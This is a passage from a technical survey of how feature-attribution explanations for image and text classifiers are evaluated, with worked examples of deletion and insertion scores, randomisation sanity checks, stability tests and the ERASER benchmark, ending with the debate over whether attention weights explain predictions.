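Even 15 million runs, enough for about 100 orderings, may give inaccurate scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when at least half of the 150,528 values are present and 0 otherwise. All the values matter equally, so each should score about 0.000007. But each ordering credits only the one value that changes the output from 0 to 1. After 100 orderings, at most 100 values have a nonzero score, each at least 1,500 times too high, and the rest have zero.

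In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) prove that this weakness extends beyond one algorithm. They treat each model run as a noisy message that carries a limited amount of information about the scores. If every feature may matter, the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. If only k of n features matter, the minimum grows roughly as k × log(n/k). With five important features, going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies the minimum by only about 2.5. This slower growth may help with a long review in which a few words decide the rating, but it helps less with images, because a horse covers thousands of pixels.

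Their demonstration used a photograph of an astronaut and a toy model whose output was the total brightness of the face plus some noise. With 800 runs, they could locate the face when they divided the picture into about 60 superpixels, but not when they scored about 10,000 pixels separately.

Similar limits appear with real classifiers. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, divided photographs into about 49 segments and explained the predictions of three image networks. They scored explanations by how much more the prediction fell when they covered the most influential pixels first than when they covered the least influential first. LIME scored 6.8% with 50 random samples, 24.1% with 400, and 25.8% with 4,000 or more. The low score with 50 samples is unsurprising, since LIME was fitting 49 weights and a constant to 50 data points. With the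 largest samples, LIME, SHAP and two simpler methods all scored between 24% and 26%, so the choice of method mattered much less than the number of samples.

Gradients avoid this problem, but a benchmark that uses Shapley values as its answer key still has to compute them.

### Redundant pixels and "not bad"

Greying out one pixel on a horse's ear will barely change the prediction, because the neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information. In the extreme case, a model outputs 1 if either of two pixels is present. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so neither appears to matter. Shapley values give each pixel half the credit, which is fairer but doesn't show that either pixel alone is enough.

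Muschalik and colleagues describe measures for such cases, called interactions. For two features, with nothing else present, the basic quantity is

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

A negative value means the features are redundant, and a positive value means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. For the two pixels, the value is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

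Words interact too. Suppose a sentiment model's output is 0 for an empty text, −0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and +0.3 for "not bad". The Shapley values are +0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". They add up to 0.3, but they make "not" look positive, although on its own it lowers the output. The interaction between the two words is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.0, which is larger than either Shapley value.

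Tables contain interactions as well. For example, latitude and longitude give an exact location only together. Across several applications, Muschalik and colleagues found that explanations that also scored pairs of features were markedly more faithful than those that scored only single features. The 23 columns of HELOC form 253 pairs, while a text of 4,761 tokens has 11.3 million and the values of a colour image form 11.3 billion.

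Dependence between pixels or between words also rules out exact conditional averages like XAI-Bench's, because nobody has a formula for the probability of the rest of a photograph or an English sentence given one part of it.

### Mixing inside the network

At every layer, a transformer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. Suppose a transformer has two layers, and in the first, attention at "bad" puts a weight of 0.6 on "not" and 0.4 on "bad" itself. In the second layer, the output draws only on the position of "bad". The second layer's attention then assigns all the importance to "bad", although that position now also holds information from "not".

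Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the attention tables of successive layers. It first averages each table with one in which every position attends only to itself, because a transformer also carries each vector forward unchanged. In the example, rollout gives 0.3 to "not" and 0.7 to "bad".

The evidence on whether this is enough is mixed. *GlobEnc* (2022) found that in BERT, maps combined across layers matched gradient-based scores better than single-layer maps did, especially in the deeper layers. But *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested attributions on six language models completing factual statements, and last-layer attention and rollout both averaged slightly worse than random attribution, while seven other established methods beat it. On the two other tasks, both attention methods did better than random.

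Attention weights may still contain useful information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025) note that averaging the weights over a model's attention heads, the parallel units that compute them, has proved unreliable. They instead used the measured effects of removing tokens to learn how much each head should count. The resulting scores were about as good as those from methods that remove tokens many times for each explanation, and took much less computation.

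Image networks mix their inputs too. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has reduced a 224 by 224 image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells by its last convolutional layer. Each cell fills 32 by 32 pixels of a Grad-CAM heat map, but the network computed it from a much wider area. A bright patch over the horse's ear may therefore partly reflect something beside the ear. A neural network trained on a table also mixes its columns, but gradients, LIME and SHAP score the original inputs, so they don't rely on what an internal position represents.

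### Which tabular measures survive

The definition of each tabular metric shows how far it can be applied to image or text classifiers, apart from the question of whether the altered inputs still look natural. For models that generate whole texts, evaluators must also decide which output to explain.

| Measure | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without top features (ROAR) | Same procedure, at a higher cost | Same procedure, at a higher cost |
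| Sign agreement | Same formula, if scores can be negative | Same formula, if scores can be negative |
| Infidelity and prediction gaps | Same formula, with noise on pixels | Need a new definition of a small change |
| Feature agreement | Needs a new K | Needs a K that varies with length |
| Input stability | Same formula, but a poor measure of visual similarity | Needs a distance between sentences and a way to match tokens |
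| Rank agreement | Loses its meaning for single pixels | Loses its meaning for long texts |
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | Only for about 20 regions or fewer | Only for about 20 tokens or groups |
| Coefficients as the answer key, and AXE | Lose their meaning | Work only if the features are dictionary words |

Feature agreement depends on how large K is relative to the number of features. With K = 5, two random rankings of 23 columns share 22% of their top features on average, while two random rankings of 150,528 values share 0.003%. With K = 20, any two explanations of a 16-token text agree completely, because the top 20 include every token. Setting K to 10% of the features gives random attribution an expected score of about 10% at any input size. Even then, two heat maps can highlight adjacent dots on the same ear and share no top pixels. Rank agreement is stricter because it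 also requires shared features to have the same rank, although it hardly matters whether a pixel ranks 3,017th or 3,018th.

AXE searches for other inputs that match on the top-ranked features. Unlike two applicants with the same debt, two photographs with the same shade of brown at pixel 4,012 may have nothing meaningful in common.

Stability tests need a measure of how far the input has moved. For images, software can still subtract one set of pixel values from another, but moving a striped pattern sideways by one pixel gives a large difference between pictures that look the same. For text, changing "a good film" to "a great film" or to "a bad film" replaces one word, so counting edits gives both changes the same distance. OpenXAI's rule that neighbours must have the same predicted class would probably exclude "a bad film", but it wouldn't measure how far "great" is from "good". Adding a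 word also changes the number of scores. "A very good film" has four and "a good film" has three, so the evaluator must first decide which scores to compare.

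## How are explanations of image classifiers scored?

Several scores used for tabular data aren't meaningful for single pixels, so researchers test explanations of image classifiers in other ways. They check whether a heat map highlights the object, whether removing the highlighted regions changes the prediction, whether the map depends on what the network has learned, and whether the map stays similar when the image changes in ways that don't affect the prediction.

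### Location

The pointing game needs photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. For each object category in a picture, the software finds the pixel with the highest score. If the pixel lies inside a box for that category, it counts as a hit:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used the game to test a new attribution method, also called RISE. The method covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. With VGG16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, RISE scored 87%, against 80% for the best older method. On MS COCO, which has busier scenes, the scores were 51% and 50%. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a method that always pointed at the middle of the picture would also score many hits.

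Overlap tests use more of the map than the pointing game, which uses only one pixel. A common version treats the highest-scoring pixels as the highlighted area and computes intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the object's outline, divided by the number in either. If the outline of a horse covers 10,000 pixels and the map highlights 8,000, of which 6,000 are on the horse, the score is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5.

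Both tests measure plausibility. Suppose a classifier has learned to predict "cow" from grass. Its probability for "cow" stays at 0.95 when the cow is painted over, but falls to 0.10 when the grass is painted over. A heat map that peaks on the cow's head scores a hit and overlaps well with the cow's outline, even though this classifier relies on the grass. A map that correctly highlights the grass scores a miss, as would a map that highlights the source tag in the horse photographs.

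Petsiuk and colleagues raise this objection themselves, giving the example of a network that recognises cars by the road. They expect a good explanation to score highly only if the classifier relies on the object.

An object's outline may be the wrong standard for scoring an explanation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left distinguishes it from an 8, but an outline of the digit leaves that space out. Location tests are more informative on artificial pictures such as FunnyBirds, where researchers can remove a beak or a wing and see whether the classifier was using it.

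### Removing regions in order

Pixel flipping, an early perturbation test for images, switched single pixels of black-and-white pictures to the opposite colour. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the picture into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image.
2. Rank the patches by their heat map scores.
3. Replace the top patch with random colours and record the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted.
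4. Replace the next patch as well, and continue until 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, have gone.

This order is called most relevant first (MoRF). Least relevant first (LeRF) starts from the other end of the ranking. Write MoRFₖ and LeRFₖ for the class score after k removals in each order, and L for the total number of removals. The area over the MoRF curve (AOPC) and the area between the two curves (ABPC) are

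AOPC = Σ (MoRF₀ − MoRFₖ) / (L + 1)

ABPC = Σ (LeRFₖ − MoRFₖ) / (L + 1)

where the sums run from k = 0 to L. Evaluators then average over many images. Higher is better for both.

Suppose a horse photograph has just five regions, and a heat map ranks them head, body, legs, grass, sky. The scores for "horse" might be:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
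| Least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Fall from 0.90, most relevant first | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gap between the two orders | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

The falls add up to 3.40, so AOPC is 3.40 / 6 = 0.57. The gaps add up to 1.90, so ABPC is 1.90 / 6 = 0.32.

A heat map with exactly the reverse ranking would still have an AOPC of 0.25, because destroying parts of an image lowers the classifier's score in any order. Its ABPC would be −0.32. Random rankings have an average ABPC of zero, whereas AOPC has to be compared with a separate random baseline.

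Samek and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with gradients and an older method, deconvolution, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. It had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Gradients did worse than random on one of them, SUN397.

All five researchers had also helped to design LRP, though they argue that the test doesn't favour it. But replacing whole patches suits methods that measure contribution, whereas OpenXAI is biased towards gradients.

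The score also depends on what replaces the removed patches. Blurring the patches or filling them with an average colour had little effect on the classifier, while random colours produced a much larger gap between the curves. The altered images also differ from those the network was trained on, so some researchers retrain it after removing the patches.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues turned ordered removal into two scores, deletion and insertion, which later papers widely adopted. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring, until none of the original image is left. The score is the area under the probability curve, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

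In the five-region example, with one replacement value throughout, deletion is 0.30 and insertion is 0.68. Restoring the top two regions produces the same picture as removing the bottom three, so the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve in reverse. Insertion minus deletion is therefore 0.38, the area between the curves. (ABPC gives 0.32 because it divides the same total by six points instead of five steps.)

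In practice, the insertion and deletion scores use different replacement values. Insertion starts from a blurred image because, on a plain canvas, the sharp edges of an oval patch of restored pixels might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

The published results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were:

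| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding grey window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

These scores are hard to judge without a random baseline. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) included such a baseline for the insertion metric. On 2,000 ImageNet images, occlusion and gradient-times-input each scored below random attribution on three of four networks. On one network, random attribution scored 0.233, occlusion 0.154 and RISE 0.546.

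The shape of a heat map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, which helps explain RISE's lead on insertion. That paper and the one that introduced the Sobol method both prefer deletion because its first steps, which affect the score most, stay close to the original photograph. The preference is partly self-interested, since RISE beat the Sobol method on insertion and the method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence* led on deletion.

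The rankings from 2015 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. They cover a few methods on old networks, and benchmarks such as M4 and LATEC have since compared more methods with more metrics.

### Random removal and the size of the scores

Ordered removal uses only the ranking of the regions. Multiplying every score by ten would change nothing. Infidelity also tests the size of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

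INFD = E[ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

where I is a random change to the input and φᵢ is the score of feature i per unit of change. The sum is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower is better.

In the horse example, removing the head and body lowers the output by 0.65. An explanation that assigns 0.40 to the head and 0.25 to the body predicts this fall exactly. One that assigns them 4.0 and 2.5 gives the same ranking but predicts a fall of 6.5, so its squared error is about 34.

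For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing squares at random positions, because single pixels are so redundant.

The best possible explanation under the infidelity score provably depends on I, the change made to the input. If I is a tiny change to one feature, the best explanation is the gradient. If I sets one feature to zero, the best is occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it. If I removes random groups of features with suitable weights, the best is the Shapley value. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how the input was changed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same formula and makes the distribution of changes part of the definition.

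A map of zeros is a useful baseline. It predicts no change in the output, so its infidelity is the average squared change. If removing squares barely changes the classifier's output, the map's infidelity will be near zero, which is almost a perfect score.

### Randomising the network

A heat map can look convincing without depending on the trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in three ways. They replaced the network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down. They also randomised each layer on its own. In the third test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their heat maps with those of properly trained networks. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in each case.

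Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. It stayed high when the signs were dropped, and the shape of a bird remained visible, because both methods multiply by the input image.

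These results led some researchers to discard the methods that failed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did. The randomisation test ranked the methods the other way round, which is a reason for caution about discarding those that fail it.

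Their first explanation is that noise scores well. The test often uses structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two maps. Two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that drew fresh random scores each time would get nearly the best possible result.

The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers barely respond to a smooth lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens in later layers. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, so a method could improve its score only by becoming less faithful.

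Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because the test cannot distinguish a large change caused by the weights from one caused by noise.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the tasks in the original sanity checks confounded the results. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the conclusions for images don't transfer directly to text.

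Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The "smooth" version averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank from 0.38 to 0.34. The "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and needs no similarity measure. It computes the entropy of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread over different values, and reports the relative rise:

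(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful map should become more disordered when the network knows nothing.

Researchers still use the original test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder's objections and reports two other similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test to complement other evaluations.

The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier that produces its own heat maps. After randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure. But their top 10% of patches had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which suggests a pass. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because any two smooth maps without negative values point in much the same direction.

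### Stability

The stability scores used for tabular data are still common for neural networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports relative input stability and max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a set distance.

"Stability" has other meanings too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) covers methods that use random samples, such as LIME, and estimates how far down the feature ranking the order remains reliable. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of selected features, which is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction.

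Most stability tests for images add a little noise and don't check whether the predicted class has changed. If the prediction switches from "horse" to "dog", the explanation should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares heat maps only when the predicted class stays the same. The benchmark, FASS, changes each picture in five ways: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise, and strong JPEG compression.

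FASS then computes three similarities between the old and new maps: SSIM, rank correlation, and the overlap between the 100 highest values (the number shared divided by the number in either set). The composite score is their average. The benchmark covers four methods, four networks and about 70,000 images from three collections. The averages for ImageNet were:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
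|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of network and image dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse 7 × 7 grid smooths out small changes. As with tabular data, a stable explanation can still be wrong.

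FASS rescales rank correlations so that 0.5 means no correlation, which makes them look stronger than they are. The published figures appear to be rescaled already, because the composite scores add up only if they are. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21, and the 0.966 for Grad-CAM to about 0.93.

Rotation and shifting gave a lower average composite score (0.497) than brightness and noise (0.557). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests based only on noise overestimate stability. But FASS doesn't rotate or shift the second map back before comparing it with the first. If the horse moves 20 pixels and the highlighted area moves with it, the explanation still highlights the same part of the horse, yet its score falls. Coarse maps lose less from such a shift, which may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead.

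The filter also removed most of the data. On average, only 0.1% of shifted pictures, 0.8% of brightened ones and 1.0% of compressed ones kept their predicted class, so the comparison is mostly between rotation and noise. For MS COCO, the researchers gave each network a new 80-class output layer without any fine-tuning, so its predictions there were probably close to arbitrary.

The published retention rates are also inconsistent. Even the highest rates listed for the five changes average only 41%, but the paper reports an average of 63% for ImageNet. Checking that the prediction is unchanged is sound, but these rates need correcting before anyone relies on them.

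## How does ERASER score explanations of text classifiers?

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark of English texts in which people have marked the snippets that support each label. In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues combined two approaches that researchers also use for images, comparison with human marks and perturbation tests. But evidence in a text has no outline as an object in an image does, and two careful readers may mark different words.

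### Seven datasets

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Complete marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment in a medical trial raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 4,761 | For part of the test set |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | For part of the test set |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | For the whole test set |
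| FEVER | Does a source support or refute a claim? | 327 | Yes |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer true, given several sentences? | 303 | Yes |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | Yes |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | Yes |

"Yes" means that the original annotators marked more or less all the evidence. For the first three datasets, they could stop once they had marked enough to justify the label. For example, if a review praises the acting five times, marking one of those sentences is enough.

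DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired people to mark all the evidence in 200 film reviews, 199 BoolQ documents and 125 medical articles. Marking a medical article took 31 minutes on average. In the validation data, the original marks covered 7% of the text of film reviews, while the complete marks covered 19%. For medical articles, the shares were 1.4% and 4.5%. When a text is only partly marked, an explanation can lose points for picking out genuine evidence that nobody marked.

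Even some of the "yes" entries are debatable. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, don't expect FEVER's marks to be complete, because each is a single continuous snippet that may leave out other relevant text.

### Agreement with human marks

Suppose a 100-token film review contains the words "the ending is an absolute triumph of quiet acting". A reader marks the six tokens "an absolute triumph of quiet acting" as the reason for the label "positive". The model's rationale is the five tokens "is an absolute triumph of", four of which the reader also marked.

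Token F1 combines precision, the share of the model's tokens that the reader also marked, with recall, the share of the reader's tokens that the model found:

precision = 4/5 = 0.80

recall = 4/6 = 0.67

token F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

Overlap F1 compares whole snippets using intersection over union, as in the image tests. Here the two snippets share four of the seven different tokens they cover, so the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. Any overlap above 0.5 counts as a match, and the software computes F1 from the number of matches. With one snippet on each side, this review scores 1. If the snippets had shared only three tokens, the overlap would have been 3/8 and the score 0.

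The threshold is hard to meet for short snippets. In e-SNLI, the average marked snippet is shorter than two tokens. If a person marks "not good" and the model marks only "good", the overlap is exactly 0.5, which isn't enough to count as a match.

Both scores need a fixed set of chosen tokens. For methods that instead give every token a score, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve. The software moves a cut-off down the ranking and records precision and recall at each point. If the six tokens that the reader marked come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 8th and 12th in the model's ranking, precision at those points is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5, 5/8 and 6/12. The average of these, one common way to compute the area, is 0.78.

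On this measure, random scores get roughly the share of tokens that people marked if the text is long, and more than that share if it is short. The published random baseline runs from 0.014 on Evidence Inference to 0.594 on CoS-E, so 0.5 would be an excellent result on Evidence Inference but worse than chance on CoS-E.

### How well people agree with each other

DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

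kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each mark 10% of the tokens in a text and agree on 95% of all tokens. Most of that agreement is on tokens that neither reader marked. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of tokens, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER across six datasets. Evidence Inference has no kappa score because only one professional marked each article.

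Human annotators don't match the marks perfectly, so explanations can't be expected to either. The annotators' token F1 is a useful point of comparison. It is 0.62 on BoolQ, 0.80 on Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, and 0.87 on FEVER. A model could in principle score higher, because for several datasets the researchers compared each annotator with the majority vote, which a model might match better than a single annotator does. But if two explanations scored 0.80 and 0.85 on e-SNLI, the difference would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is more sensible.

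### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Agreement with people measures plausibility. For faithfulness, ERASER has two scores, which use the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose the classifier gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 if we remove the five-token rationale, and to 0.85 if we keep only those five tokens. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a perfectly sufficient rationale scores zero.

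A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the review has a second line of equally strong praise, deleting the first may not change the prediction, so comprehensiveness would be near zero. The first line would still do well on sufficiency, because the classifier would make the same prediction from that line alone.

The two scores can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a model of four features, whose output, rescaled to a probability, is 1 for the full input. The rationale made of features 2 and 3 has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while the one made of features 3 and 4 has 0.70 and 0.95. The first therefore has the better (lower) sufficiency and the second the better (higher) comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers this model's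 output, so the reversal can occur even when a model behaves predictably in that respect.

Attribution methods produce scores rather than rationales, so someone has to decide how many tokens to take. One option in ERASER is to take as many as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, in the manner of the AOPC score for images. For the 100-token review, the figures might be:

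| Top tokens | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when removed | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fall when only these remain | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

The published formula also includes a starting step of 0%, so it divides by six. Removing nothing causes no fall in probability, so the average comprehensiveness is 2.90/6 = 0.48. For sufficiency, the same step means keeping nothing. If the classifier gives an empty text a 0.20 probability of being positive, the fall at that step is 0.70, and the average is 1.10/6 = 0.18. The classifier's response to an empty text therefore affects the sufficiency score of every explanation.

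On short texts the small percentages hardly mean anything. In a 16-token e-SNLI example, 1% and 5% both come to less than one token.

Comprehensiveness is similar to OpenXAI's prediction gap on important features. But OpenXAI adds a little noise to a number and counts any change in the model's predicted probability, while ERASER deletes the whole word and counts only a drop in that probability as positive.

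### What the first results showed

DeYoung and colleagues tested attention weights, gradients and LIME on classifiers that were ordinary in 2019. For the shorter texts they used BERT followed by an LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time. For the two longest datasets they had to replace BERT with fixed word vectors. The results are now mainly of historical interest. These are the averages for three of the datasets:

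| Dataset and method | Agreement (area under curve) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Evidence Inference: gradient | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| Evidence Inference: LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Evidence Inference: random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| Movie Reviews: attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movie Reviews: gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
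| Movie Reviews: LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movie Reviews: random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI: attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI: gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI: LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI: random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On Evidence Inference, attention matched human judgments far better than any other method, yet removing the tokens it scored highest had no effect on the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues took the agreement scores as a sign that attention can give plausible explanations that aren't faithful.

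The 0.506 may, however, be a result of tied scores. If the attention weights were so even across thousands of tokens that they all tied, the precision-recall curve would have only two points. At recall 0, standard software sets precision to 1 by convention. At recall 1, precision is the share of tokens that people marked, about 0.013. The area under a straight line between these points is (1 + 0.013)/2, or 0.507. Attention's other two scores on this dataset are also almost the same as those of random scores, as we would expect from ties. On BoolQ, the other dataset with very long texts, attention scored 0.525, close to the 0.53 or so that ties would give.

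The classifier also performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429 over three classes. DeYoung and colleagues note that when a model does badly at its task, the differences between token rankings tend to be small. In that case, a comprehensiveness score near zero is weak evidence about attention in particular.

The results on Movie Reviews are firmer evidence because that classifier had an F1 of 0.970. Of the three explanation methods, attention agreed most with people's explanations and LIME least, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness and attention the lowest. Anyone who wanted to know what the classifier used would have chosen the wrong method if they had relied on the agreement score alone.

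Plausibility and faithfulness don't always conflict. On e-SNLI, LIME had the best result on all three scores, and its comprehensiveness of 0.437 was about four times that of attention. Across the seven datasets, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six. Part of LIME's lead may come from the test itself, because LIME and ERASER both delete words and measure the change in probability.

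### The dispute over attention

The low scores for attention fit an argument that began earlier in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

For LSTM classifiers, they found neither. On the IMDB film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, which suggests that this mixing causes much of the weak correlation.

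They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for other attention weights that gave the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The replacement weights highlighted "was" instead, and the classifier's output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for the same review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

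In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights and has only one output to preserve, which makes it unsurprising that other combinations exist. The trained network would never have produced those combinations, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layers that compute them.

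They also checked whether attention mattered. On a dataset of news articles, a classifier that gave every word equal weight had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned attention. Because the classifier hardly needs the learned weights on this dataset, shuffling them can't show much about whether attention explains its predictions.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original models' predictions while using different attention weights. They then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDB, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered for the task, and the alternatives were not as good. The test showed no such difference on hospital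 records about anaemia.

These results are evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but they don't show that the weights rank the words of a given review by their effect on the prediction. The correlations that both sides accept are also weak. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens could use methods designed to produce them.

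*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the dispute as unresolved and notes that the earlier studies mostly covered classifiers, not models that write text.

### Models that select before they predict

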